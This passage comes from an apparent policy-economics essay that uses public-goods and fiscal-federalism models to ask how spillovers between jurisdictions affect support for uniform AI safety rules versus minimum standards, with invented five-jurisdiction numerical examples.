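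If the United States loses its lead because of its own rule, its preferred strictness already accounts for that loss. The spillover is the effect on everyone else, and whether it is good or bad depends on the country. Japan might feel less safe if China led, while China's government would presumably be pleased. We would also need to know whether the new leader is more or less careful than the old one, and how each side responds to the other's speed, which is the subject of models of AI races.

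### How large the spillover is

We cannot determine the spillover strength, β, from either incident. We would need to know how much one more unit of strictness in the United States would reduce expected harm in Australia, but so far we have seen only a few harms under the existing rules.

A rough estimate multiplies the expected harm that one country's models cause in another by the share of that harm a stricter rule would prevent. If models developed in the United States cause an expected $100 million of harm a year in Australia, and a stricter American rule would prevent a tenth of it, Australia gains $10 million a year, minus the effect of any leakage. The expected harm is harder to estimate than the share prevented because most of it may come from rare disasters that haven't happened yet. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that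 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications of the breach minor but warned that there might be more serious ones in other areas. Two analysts could agree with him on both points and still arrive at values of β that differ by a factor of ten.

The size of the spillover also depends on which jurisdiction acts. Stricter rules in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, protect Australians much more than stricter rules in Australia, which has no comparable developer, protect Americans. Blomquist and colleagues note that most risks may come from a handful of countries while the consequences affect everyone. With five jurisdictions, a realistic model would need 20 values of β instead of one, because each jurisdiction affects each of the others differently.

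A country can also make itself less dependent on other countries' rules. The Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. A government review has also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. If Australia can enforce such rules against a company in California, it will gain less when California tightens its own rules further.

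### Three ways efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. A public good is something that people can use without reducing what is left for others, and from which nobody can exclude them, such as clean air. Hirshleifer considered two alternatives to the sum. If *x* is the effort of each member of a group and *X* is the amount of the good that everyone gets, the three rules are:

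- Sum: *X* is the total of all the *x*'s. Emission cuts work this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.
- Weakest link: *X* is the smallest *x*. If each farmer along a river maintains one stretch of the dike, the water comes in at the lowest stretch.
- Best shot: *X* is the largest *x*. If several laboratories look for a vaccine and share what they find, everyone gets the best one.

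Take five jurisdictions with strictness levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Change | Strictness levels | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| The laxest moves from 2 to 3 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| The strictest moves from 6 to 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 21 | 2 | 7 |
| All move to 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Raising either the laxest or the strictest jurisdiction's effort by one adds 1 to the sum. Raising the laxest also adds 1 to the weakest link, while raising the strictest adds 1 to the best shot instead. Once the laxest has moved to 3, it is tied with another jurisdiction at the bottom, so both would have to raise their effort before the weakest link improves again.

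A uniform rule at 4 leaves the sum unchanged, raises the weakest link from 2 to 4 and lowers the best shot from 6 to 4. Two governments can therefore agree on the facts of a proposal and still disagree about whether it makes the world safer, because one is thinking of a measure that depends on the weakest effort, like a dike, and the other of one that depends on the strongest, like developing a vaccine.

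The value of β also depends on how the jurisdictions' efforts combine. Under the sum rule, a jurisdiction gains equally from an extra unit of effort by any of the others. Under the weakest-link rule, it gains only from an extra unit by the jurisdiction with the lowest effort, and under the best-shot rule, only from one by the jurisdiction with the highest. Models with a single constant β therefore assume that efforts add up.

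Free riding also differs across the three cases. Hirshleifer showed that groups undersupply a public good less under the weakest link than under the sum, and more under the best shot. A farmer with the lowest stretch of dike can't rely on the neighbours' higher stretches, because water can still come in over the low one. A laboratory that expects another to find the vaccine can stop looking and lose nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with participants who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

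This is less reassuring for weakest-link measures when jurisdictions have different preferences. If the laxest of the five wants only 2, all five get 2, even though none is free riding. The other four would have to persuade or pay it to do more, and any effort they make above 2 is wasted in the meantime.

### Which safety measures follow which rule

Protecting model weights from theft looks like a weakest-link problem when a developer stores copies of the same model in several countries. Every copy is equally useful to a thief, so the developer is only as safe as the least secure of those countries. A country that stores no weights isn't one of the links, however lax its rules are. If developers hold different models, the least secure developer may have only a mediocre model, which few thieves want and which would let them do less damage. Security at the developers with the best models should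 therefore count for more than a strict weakest-link rule implies.

Incident reporting is closer to a sum, because each report adds something to what regulators know, even if some countries require no reports. Blomquist and colleagues would probably disagree, because they place monitoring systems under the weakest link. They compare these systems to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start in any of them. Reporting could also be a best shot. If California required OpenAI to report every incident worldwide and published the reports, a second law with the same duty would add little. The Medicare breach supports this only in part, since Australia needed a prompt report addressed to its own government.

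Blomquist and colleagues suggest treating safety research as a best shot, at least for breakthroughs such as a method to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended. Once one team has found the method, others can use it. Much other research is better treated as a sum, because ten teams that each find a few flaws in a testing method together improve it more than the best of them could alone. A breakthrough also protects people only where developers adopt it, so adoption may be a weakest link.

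The best-shot model also fails if the jurisdiction with the best result keeps it secret. Blomquist and colleagues think this is likely for some kinds of research, because safety work often makes models more capable too and governments don't want to hand capabilities to rivals. They consider testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans fairly easy to separate from capabilities, but not research on making advanced systems do what their developers intend.

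### Why jurisdictions may do too little

Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others. Governments are also tempted to free ride. A great power might still do a lot on its own if its own benefit is large enough. Others would then benefit without an agreement, although rivalry between great powers could undo some of the gain.

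The paper also describes the drawbacks of treating AI safety as a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that create most of the risk may feel less responsible. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development. The paper bases its argument on comparisons with climate change, nuclear safety and global health, international statements on AI, and discussions with other researchers. It does not estimate how much one country's effort improves another's safety, and it ends with a research agenda instead of policy proposals.

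Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a similar argument about what happens after prevention fails. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on testing models and restricting their release, and contain little about how companies, governments and operators of power grids or hospitals would act together in a crisis. Mengesha attributes this to the same incentive problem, in which many people benefit from preparation but the burden falls on the few who must slow down or keep emergency capacity ready.

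Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and public authorities file advance plans for what they would do if a particular event occurred. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It could reward good plans, for example with access to public computing resources, and companies could forfeit a deposit if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha considers binding global rules unrealistic for now and would start within single countries or between pairs of them.

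The evidence is again by analogy. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, although Mengesha concedes that countries' capacity to report lags behind their commitments. The closest to a direct test is a climate experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which cooperation collapsed when participants didn't know how much they had to contribute to avert a catastrophe. Governments don't know how much effort would avert an AI catastrophe either, but they can talk for years and watch each other's conduct, which may make cooperation easier than in a laboratory game.

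The Medicare breach happened three months after Mengesha's paper and illustrates part of its argument. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. An agreed contact and procedure could have saved most of the nine days the warning took to reach the prime minister's office. The other 83 days passed before OpenAI sent the email, so a registry could have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had committed to deadlines for detecting and reporting such incidents.

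## Testing support for a single uniform rule

Suppose a group of governments considers requiring the same level of pre-release testing in every member country, with none allowed to require more or less. Each government's gain or loss depends on how far that level is from the one it would choose for itself, and on how the rule changes what the other governments do. Economists have studied this trade-off at least since 1972, when Wallace Oates applied it to federal states.

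### Oates's trade-off

Oates compared two ways of providing a public good. In one, each region decides how much to provide, and in the other, a central government decides for all of them. A region that decides alone counts only what its own residents gain. If it cleans its sewage before releasing it into a river, the towns downstream benefit too, but they have no vote in the region, so it cleans less than would be best for everyone. A central government counts benefits wherever they arise, but Oates assumed it would provide the same amount everywhere, so a region that wants a lot and one that wants little would both get something in between.

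If there are no spillovers and a public good costs the same whichever government provides it, regions that each choose the efficient amount for themselves do at least as well as they would under any uniform amount set by a central government. This result is known as the decentralisation theorem, and *Fiscal Federalism and Monetary Unions* (Berriel, Gonzalez-Aguado and colleagues, 2023) quotes its original statement. With spillovers, either arrangement can be better. Strong spillovers favour the central government, and large differences in taste favour the regions.

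A uniform AI safety rule likewise gets lax jurisdictions to do more, which makes their neighbours safer, and holds nearly every jurisdiction to a level it wouldn't have chosen.

### Is uniformity the real problem?

Lockwood (2002), in *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization*, objects that Oates assumed uniformity instead of deriving it from how governments make decisions. The assumption also doesn't match how governments spend money. The formulas for US federal block grants, for example, include a state's income per head and how heavily it taxes its residents. Besley and Coate (2003) raised the same objection in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*.

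But if a well-meaning central government can treat each region differently, it can account for both spillovers and differences in taste, so it should decide everything. Ventura (2019) calls this conclusion "boring (and absurd!)". The critics therefore turned to politics for another reason why central decisions go wrong.

In Lockwood's model, each region has one possible project, such as an airport, which benefits the region and may help or harm the others. Delegates from all regions vote on packages of projects, and all regions share the cost through taxes. A delegate judges a project elsewhere by whether its spillover is worth more to her region than her region's share of the cost. The legislature funds the projects that pass this test. If none do, it funds projects in a bare majority of regions, choosing those that burden the others least. In both cases, the legislature disregards how much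 a project benefits its own region.

In Ventura's simplified version of this model, regional governments ignore spillovers and the union government ignores local benefits, so the decision should go to whichever ignores less.

This could be a serious problem for AI rules because most countries have no frontier developer. In a worldwide vote on how to test frontier models, their governments would consider the protection they get but have little reason to consider the costs to the United States and China. They might vote for a much stricter rule than the total benefit justifies.

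Besley and Coate looked at elections instead. As Lockwood describes their model, voters elect delegates who want more public spending than the voters themselves do, because such delegates capture more of the common tax revenue for their region. Separate decisions can then be better even when the regions are identical, as long as spillovers are weak. In Oates's model, separate decisions have no such advantage, since a uniform policy does identical regions no harm. But Besley and Coate's overall result, as Agrawal and colleagues summarize it, is similar to Oates's. Separate decisions are better when spillovers are weak, and central decisions are better when spillovers are strong.

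These models assume a shared budget, which a common safety rule lacks. Each jurisdiction bears most of the cost of its own strictness, so delegates can't draw on common funds. And if the proposal is a uniform rule, we don't need a theory to explain why it would be uniform. Oates's trade-off is therefore a good place to start, and the critics' arguments become important when we ask whether governments could agree on something better.

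### Five jurisdictions and a payoff formula

An invented example shows how the trade-off works in numbers. Take jurisdictions A to E again, but let D and E want 5 and 6 instead of 7 and 9, so that the preferred strictness *t* is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each jurisdiction's payoff is:

payoff = −½ × (own strictness − *t*)² + β × (sum of the others' strictness)

The first part is the jurisdiction's loss from having a rule other than the one it prefers for itself. The loss is 0.5 at one step away, 2 at two steps and 4.5 at three, so it grows faster than the distance. The second part is the spillover, assuming that efforts add up and that β is the same for everyone. If β is 0.25, two extra units of strictness elsewhere make up for being one step off at home.

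Without an agreement, each jurisdiction sets its rule at its own *t*, because its rule has no effect on the second part of its payoff. It has no incentive to go below *t* when the others are strict, so this formula leaves out free riding. The five still do too little as a group, because none of them counts the benefit to the other four.

For each jurisdiction, raising the number in a uniform rule by one makes the other four one unit stricter, a benefit of 4β. Each jurisdiction therefore prefers *t* + 4β, the point at which the domestic loss from a further small increase equals the benefit from abroad. The median jurisdiction, C, prefers 4 + 4β, which beats every other uniform rule in a majority vote.

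The result that stronger spillovers make the median country want a stricter rule depends partly on the formula. In *International Unions*, Alesina, Angeloni and Etro assume that a country's own effort and its neighbours' effort can partly replace each other. In their model, the median country may want a lower common level when spillovers grow, because it already gets enough from the others. This could also happen with AI. A government that learns about most incidents from foreign reports may see little point in a stricter reporting duty for all.

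### Who gains from the median's rule

E, the strictest jurisdiction, can gain from a uniform rule that makes it laxer, because the rule raises the total strictness of the others. When β is 0.25, C's favourite uniform rule is 4 + 4 × 0.25 = 5. E has to relax from 6 to 5, so it loses ½ × 1² = 0.5. The other four's total strictness rises from 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 without the agreement to 4 × 5 = 20 under the rule. E gains 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 from those 6 extra units, for a net gain of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

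The table shows each jurisdiction's gain over no agreement when the rule is C's favourite.

| β | Rule | A (2) | B (3) | C (4) | D (5) | E (6) | In favour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | −2.92 | −0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.92 | 2 | −4.6 |
| 0.25 | 5 | −4 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | −5 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
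| 1 | 8 | −4 | 2.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 16 | 4 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 18 | 25 | 31 | 5 | 85 |

Three of the five jurisdictions support the rule once β reaches about 0.18, four once it reaches about 0.71, and all five once it reaches about 1.43. A majority is therefore fairly easy to get in this example, but unanimity is very hard. At a β of 1.43, a jurisdiction gains almost three times as much from one more unit of strictness in a single other jurisdiction as it loses when its own rule is one step away from the strictness it prefers.

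The supporters are the median and the stricter jurisdictions. A loses more as β rises from 0 to 0.5, even though it cares more about what the others do. The rule gets stricter as β rises, so A has to move further from 2, and it was already benefiting from the strictness of D and E without having to be stricter itself.

When β is 0.25, even a milder uniform rule would not win over A or B. The uniform rule A likes best is 3. A would lose only 0.5 at home under that rule, but the others' total would fall from 18 to 12, and A would lose another 1.5 as a result. A would therefore be worse off by 2 even if it could choose the number itself. No uniform rule leaves A better off than no agreement unless β exceeds 1.25, or B unless β exceeds 0.625. Weakening a uniform rule may therefore fail to persuade a reluctant government, at least if that government benefits from the strictness of others.

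At the other end, a slightly stricter rule can win more votes. When β is 0.15, C's favourite is 4.6, and only C and D prefer it to no agreement. A rule at 5 would also get E's vote, because E loses less by relaxing to 5 than to 4.6. This could happen in Lockwood's legislature, where the last vote is always between the surviving proposal and the status quo. Delegates who look ahead therefore vote for the most popular proposal among those that would survive the last vote. In the example, they would settle on a rule of about 4.8, just strict enough to get E's vote. With such voting, some uniform rule wins once β reaches about 0.11, instead of 0.18.

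### When the majority gains and the group loses

At a β of 0.25, three of the five jurisdictions gain a total of 2.75, and the other two lose a total of 5.25. The rule would win a majority vote but leave the five worse off by 2.5 overall. Adding up payoffs this way assumes that a gain of 1 is worth the same in every jurisdiction, for example because all payoffs are measured in money.

Ventura notes that majorities favour central decisions partly because they can impose their views on minorities concentrated in particular regions. Here C, D and E impose their views on A and B.

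We can work out when a uniform rule raises the total. Let *n* be the number of jurisdictions and *x* the amount by which the rule exceeds their average preferred strictness. Let σ be the standard deviation of their preferences, which measures how widely they differ. Compared with no agreement, the rule has two effects:

- The losses at home add up to ½*n*(*x*² + σ²). The part with σ² is there even if the rule equals the average, because it still ignores the differences between jurisdictions.
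- Total strictness rises by *nx*, and each of these units benefits *n* − 1 others, so the spillover gains add up to β*n*(*n* − 1)*x*.

The gains exceed the losses by the most when *x* = β(*n* − 1). The total gain is then:

½*n* × ([β(*n* − 1)]² − σ²)

This is positive only if β(*n* − 1) is greater than σ. The condition expresses Oates's trade-off between the value of the spillovers from one more unit of strictness in each of the other jurisdictions, on the left, and how much tastes differ, on the right.

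In the example, the preferences differ from their average of 4 by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of these differences average 2, so σ is the square root of 2, about 1.41, and β has to exceed 1.41 ÷ 4, or about 0.35. The median and the average are both 4, so C's favourite rule is also the best uniform rule for the group. For any β between 0.18 and 0.35, a majority supports this rule even though it would lower the total.

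The condition also suggests that a uniform rule does better in a larger group. With β still at 0.25 and σ at 1.41, five jurisdictions are too few to meet the condition, but seven are enough. Berriel and colleagues find a similar threshold in a model of fiscal unions, although centralisation has a different drawback there. The central authority can treat countries differently but has poor information about what each one wants. Central decisions are still better than separate ones once the group is large enough, because the harm from ignoring spillovers grows with the number of countries.

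This result holds only if each new member's strictness helps the others as much as an existing member's does, so it gives limited grounds for optimism about a worldwide AI rule. Adding a country with no frontier developer does little for the other members, and its different preferences may increase σ.

### What uniformity costs

Suppose β is 0.25 and all five jurisdictions agree to be one unit stricter than they would be alone. Their rules are then 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each loses 0.5 at home and gains 1 from the other four, so each is better off by 0.5.

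| Agreement at β = 0.25 | Average strictness | Who gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule at 5 | 5 | C, D, E | −2.5 |
| Each one unit above its own *t* | 5 | Everyone | 2.5 |

The average strictness is the same, so the entire difference of 5 comes from uniformity. This illustrates the critics' point that an agreement allowing for different preferences gets the benefit of the spillovers without the loss that made Oates cautious.

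Its weakness is that someone has to know what each jurisdiction would do alone. Alesina and colleagues consider policies tailored to each country unrealistic because others can't observe, or at least can't verify, a country's preferences. If A claims it would choose 1, its duty under the agreement is only 2, which is what it would choose anyway, and its gain doubles from 0.5 to 1. If all five understate their preferences by one unit, each ends up with the rule it would have had without an agreement, and the whole gain disappears.

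Voters can produce much the same result without anyone lying. *On the strategic use of representative democracy in international agreements* (Rota-Graziosi, 2006) models two countries, one of which provides a public good that also benefits the other. The second country can pay the first to provide more. Before the countries negotiate, voters in each choose a representative who values the public good less than the median voter does, because such a representative gets a better deal. When both countries do this, they cancel the gains from cooperation.

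This is the opposite of what happens in Besley and Coate's model, where voters choose big spenders, probably because others share the bill. A reluctant delegate is useful when each country bears its own costs. AI safety rules are closer to that case, so we should expect governments to send negotiators who play down how much safety they want.

Rota-Graziosi's remedy is to write the ratification procedure into the treaty and require a referendum in both countries after the negotiations. Voters then have less reason to choose an extreme negotiator, since they will vote on the result themselves. A referendum on whether to negotiate at all does worse, because in the model it leads voters to reject any treaty.

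Even honest governments may fail to communicate their preferences. Berriel and colleagues compare this to gift-giving, citing research by Waldfogel in which holiday presents from extended family lost about a third of their value because they didn't match the recipient's taste. A government's preferences are much more complicated than a person's taste in gifts, and it often has to explain them to officials whose interests differ from its own.

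A majority vote on one number avoids much of this trouble, because governments can't move the median in their favour by exaggerating. Lockwood gives another reason uniformity can be better than a political bargain. A benevolent planner who has to fund all projects or none must weigh their local benefits, which the legislature in his model ignores. Under some conditions, this leads to a better outcome than either the legislature's choice or separate decisions.

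A uniform rule may therefore be worth accepting when governments can't check each other's claims and the spillovers are strong. At a β of 0.5, the uniform rule leaves the group 5 better off than no agreement. At 0.25, governments that can't make a tailored agreement work would do better with no agreement than with a uniform rule, although a floor might suit them better than either.

### When spillovers count against the rule

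So far, stronger spillovers have mostly increased support for the uniform rule. If E wants 11 instead of 6, with everyone else as before and no upper limit on the scale, C is still the median. When β is 0.1, C's favourite uniform rule is still 4.4, but all five jurisdictions now lose under that rule.

| Jurisdiction | Own strictness | Loss at home | Others' total strictness | Value of the change in others | Overall |
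|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 4.4 | −2.88 | 23 → 17.6 | −0.54 | −3.42 |
| B | 3 → 4.4 | −0.98 | 22 → 17.6 | −0.44 | −1.42 |
| C | 4 → 4.4 | −0.08 | 21 → 17.6 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| D | 5 → 4.4 | −0.18 | 20 → 17.6 | −0.24 | −0.42 |
| E | 11 → 4.4 | −21.78 | 14 → 17.6 | +0.36 | −21.42 |

The rule makes A, B and C stricter by a combined 4.2 units but makes D and E laxer by a combined 7.2. Most of that reduction comes from E, whose strict rules had been protecting the other four countries. C would still prefer no agreement, even though this is the uniform rule it likes best.

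Without spillovers, C would be indifferent to the rule, because E's strictness would not benefit it. With spillovers, C does benefit from E's strictness, and it opposes the rule because it would lose some of that benefit. The rule doesn't lose any supporters, since no government strictly gains from it in either case. If having the same rule as everyone else brought C some small advantage, that might have won its vote without spillovers but might not be enough with them.

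A higher β makes C lose more from E becoming less strict, but it also raises the uniform rule, which makes every country except E stricter. The first effect is larger at low values of β. C's net loss peaks at 0.78 when β is about 0.31, and C gains only when β exceeds 0.625, which puts the rule above 6.5. A majority supports the rule once β reaches about 0.69, almost four times the threshold when E wanted 6.

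The distance between E and the median does not affect which number wins, but an analyst needs a decent estimate of that distance to tell whether the winning number beats no agreement.

The formula for C's gain shows what to look for. With *n* jurisdictions, the median gains from its own favourite rule only if:

β > 2*n* × (average *t* − median *t*) ÷ (*n* − 1)²

When E wants 6, the average and the median are equal, so C gains from any positive spillover. When E wants 11, the average is 5 and the median is 4, which gives the threshold of 0.625. C also gains from any positive spillover if one extremely lax jurisdiction brings the average below the median, because the rule mainly raises that jurisdiction's standard.

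Lockwood gives an example in which stronger spillovers weaken the case for central decisions for a different reason. With five regions and weak spillovers, his legislature funds three projects, because a majority takes three regions. When the spillover from each project rises from 0.1 to just above 0.2, one project becomes worth its cost to every region, and the delegates fund only that one. The central decision goes from being 0.3 better in total than separate decisions to about 1 worse.

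In the model by Alesina and colleagues, by contrast, stronger spillovers never shrink a union, because countries receive them only as members. In the five-jurisdiction example, everyone receives them with or without an agreement. Which model fits better depends on the safety measure. A group of governments can keep confidential test results to itself, so an agreement to share them is more like the union. Guarding model weights better is more like the five-jurisdiction example, because governments outside the group benefit too.

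The case with E at 11 is easiest to imagine within the United States. Suppose a federal law replaced all state rules on frontier AI with one rule weaker than California's. Texas, which can now benefit from California's law without passing its own, might lose from the federal rule even if it was exactly as strict as Texas wanted. The formula gives the same weight to a unit of strictness in every state, but relaxing the rule in California, where most of the large developers are, would harm other states more than relaxing an equally strict rule in a state with no developers.

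## Testing support for a minimum standard

If a federal AI law set only a minimum, California could keep its stricter rule and Texas would still benefit from it. Some governments that would vote against a uniform rule therefore have reason to vote for a minimum standard set at the same level.

### The five jurisdictions under a floor

Take A to E again, with preferred strictness levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the same payoff formula.

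With β at 0.25, C's favourite uniform rule was 5, because every step up made the four others stricter too. A floor between 4 and 5 raises only A's and B's standards along with C's. Each further step benefits C by 2β instead of 4β, so its favourite floor is 4 + 2 × 0.25 = 4.5. Likewise, B's favourite is 3.25, D's is 5.75 and E's is 7, while A wants no floor above the 2 it would choose anyway. The median, 4.5, beats every other floor in a majority vote.

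At this floor, C moves up by half a unit and loses 0.125 at home. A moves up by 2.5 and B by 1.5. C gains 4 × 0.25 = 1 from these increases, so it is better off by 0.875. D and E make no change and gain 1.125 each.

| Agreement at β = 0.25 | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule at 5 | −4 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Floor at 4.5 | −2.625 | −0.375 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
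| Floor at 3.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The same three jurisdictions support both the uniform rule and the majority's floor, but the group is worse off under the uniform rule and very slightly better off under the floor. Total safety effort is almost as high under the floor, at 24.5 compared with 25 under the uniform rule.

A milder floor can also win over a reluctant government, which a milder uniform rule couldn't do in this example. Lowering the floor doesn't weaken standards in D and E, so B gains from any floor between 2 and 4. But no floor helps A unless β exceeds 1.25, the same threshold as for a uniform rule.

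The best floor for the group as a whole is 3.5, which four of the five support. But the majority prefers 4.5, because C considers only its own costs and benefits, not what the extra unit costs A and B. Even the best floor gains the group much less than the 2.5 it would gain if each jurisdiction became one unit stricter than it would be alone, because the extra effort under a floor comes from the jurisdictions that least want to make it.

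Whether the rule sets a floor or a uniform level matters most when spillovers are weak. The table shows the result for each type of rule when the median country chooses that level.

| β | Floor | Votes for the floor | Total | Uniform rule | Votes for the uniform rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −2.5 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 3 | −1.72 | 4.4 | 2 | −4.6 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.125 | 5 | 3 | −2.5 |
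| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 35 | 8 | 4 | 35 |

Once β exceeds about 0.57, C's favourite floor is above 6. It then binds all five countries, so it has the same effect as a uniform rule.

### If the strictest jurisdiction is far from the rest

If E wants 11 instead of 6 and β is 0.1, all five jurisdictions reject the median's uniform rule, mainly because it would cut E's strictness from 11 to 4.4.

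C's favourite floor is 4.2. Under it, A loses 2.28 and B loses 0.48, while C gains 0.32 and D and E gain 0.36 each, so three of the five countries support it. The gains and losses would be the same if E wanted 6, because the floor doesn't change what E does.

This makes a floor much easier to assess than a uniform rule. An analyst only needs to know that the strictest jurisdiction is above the floor, not by how much. The group as a whole still loses 1.72 in this example, so the easier vote doesn't make the floor a better rule.

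### Why a small spillover can change the vote

So far, each jurisdiction has had a single preference. Crémer and Palfrey (2000), in *Federal mandates by popular demand*, let voters within a jurisdiction differ. In their model, all voters together first choose a floor, and then the voters in each jurisdiction choose its rule by majority. The voters choose a floor that is too strict, even though there are no spillovers.

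An invented example with three jurisdictions of three voters each shows how this happens.

| Jurisdiction | What its voters want | Rule without a floor | Rule with a floor at 5 | Voters who gain | Voters who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The nine voters' median preference is 5, which becomes the floor. In P and Q, the voters who want 5 lose the vote at home but can use the federal floor to overrule their neighbours. R's voters lose nothing by asking for a strict floor, since their own rule is stricter. The floor leaves four voters worse off and two better off.

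The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Crémer and Palfrey (2002) explain in *An Equilibrium Model of Federal Mandates* that a floor doesn't affect jurisdictions whose median voter prefers a standard above it, but more than half of the voters lose in each jurisdiction whose median voter prefers one below it.

Their 2002 draft then adds positive spillovers. In its simpler case, the effects are separable, so other jurisdictions' efforts make a voter better off without changing how much she wants her own jurisdiction to do. The payoff formula for A to E has this property too.

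Even a very small spillover then turns majority opposition to floors into majority support. In the example, R's three voters were indifferent, but now they gain a little from the extra effort in P and Q, so the count changes from two in favour and four against to five in favour and four against.

The same happens with countries A to E. If β is zero, a floor at 4 hurts A and B and helps no country. If β is 0.01, C's favourite floor is 4.02, and C, D and E all support it. But they gain only about 0.03 each, while A loses 2.03 and B loses 0.5.

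The vote count changes dramatically, although almost nothing has changed for anyone. Crémer and Palfrey note that the sum of the voters' payoffs still falls when spillovers are this small. The support would also be fragile. If negotiating and enforcing the floor reduced each jurisdiction's payoff by just 0.05, C, D and E would oppose it too.

A better reason to accept a floor that looks too strict may be that local rules don't always match what voters want. The model assumes that each jurisdiction's rule reflects its median voter. *Federal Mandates with Local Agenda Setters* (Crémer and Palfrey, 2000) shows that where somebody controls which proposals come to a vote, federal standards can counterbalance the resulting distortions. For example, if a committee chair keeps a popular AI safety bill from coming to a vote in a state legislature, a federal minimum might bring that state's rule closer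 to the one its median voter prefers.

### When strict jurisdictions cut back

In the draft's other case, efforts in different jurisdictions can replace each other. A voter's payoff is:

payoff = *t* × ln(own effort + β × the others' total effort) − own effort

The expression in brackets is the protection her jurisdiction enjoys, whoever provides it. The logarithm, ln, makes each further unit of protection worth less than the one before. Under this formula, the median voter in each jurisdiction wants protection equal to *t* and supplies only what the others don't:

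own effort = *t* − β × the others' total effort

A jurisdiction therefore cuts its own effort by β for each unit of effort elsewhere, unless a floor prevents it. In a simple example, three jurisdictions have *t* of 1, 2 and 3, and β is 0.25.

| | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort without a floor | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Effort with a floor at 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 2.47 | 4.6 |
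| Change in payoff | −0.36 | +0.2 | +0.2 | |

The laxest jurisdiction adds one unit of effort, but the two stricter ones cut back by 0.2 each, so total effort rises by only 0.6. The stricter jurisdictions benefit from the floor because they get the same protection with less effort.

Crémer and Palfrey show that raising the minimum standard never reduces total effort in this model. They also show that it distributes the effort badly, because the jurisdictions that want the most protection may do less than before. The laxest jurisdiction has to do more and gets less help from its neighbours.

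Whether a strict jurisdiction would cut back an AI rule depends on what the rule requires. Illinois might drop its yearly audit if a federal law required a similar one, since a second audit of the same company would add little. If Ohio tightened its rules on protecting model weights, Illinois would have less reason to relax its own, because a thief could still steal the copy in Illinois. Legislatures are also slow to repeal safety laws, so a strict state might instead cut back by passing fewer new ones, which would be hard to observe.

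### A vote without an overall winner

A floor can also complicate majority voting. The median result assumes single-peaked preferences, but under a floor, a voter's preferences can have two peaks.

When β is 0.4, for example, C likes floors of 4.8 and 5.2 equally, and a floor of 5 slightly less. As the floor rises from 4.8 to 5, C's costs grow faster than its benefits from A and B. Above 5, the floor also binds D, and the added benefit to C makes a further increase worthwhile again. C's vote still decides the outcome here, because A and B always want a lower floor and D and E always want a higher one.

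With substitution, the consequences can be worse, as an example from Crémer and Palfrey shows. It has three jurisdictions whose median voters have *t* of 1, 2 and 3. Each jurisdiction also has one voter at 0.5 and one at 5, and β is 0.9. Two floors, −2.5 and 2, are locally stable, meaning neither loses to a floor slightly above or below it. But −2.5 loses to a floor of 3, and 2 loses to −5, so neither is an overall winner.

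Working out the votes between three of these floors gives a cycle:

| Contest | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| −5 against −2.5 | −2.5 | 6 to 3 |
| −2.5 against 2 | 2 | 5 to 4 |
| 2 against −5 | −5 | 5 to 4 |

The last result looks strange because the voters who prefer a floor of −5 to one of 2 include the one in the laxest jurisdiction who wants a lot of protection. With a floor of −5, the strictest jurisdiction makes an effort of about 8.7, and she gets most of the benefit without bearing the burden. She would lose this advantage with a floor of 2.

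The cycle in this example depends on negative effort levels, which the draft allows because it puts no lower limit on effort. For air pollution, negative effort could mean subsidising emissions, but it is hard to imagine testing a model for less than zero weeks. If effort can't go below zero and everything else in the example stays the same, a floor of 2 beats every other floor and the cycle disappears.

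The abstract of the published version, *An equilibrium voting model of federal standards with externalities* (2006), still reports an example with no overall majority winner. The draft's numbers show that a majority winner isn't guaranteed, but they give little reason to expect cycles in a vote on AI safety. Even in the example, a majority prefers either of the two locally stable floors to no floor.

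### How a floor can increase conflict

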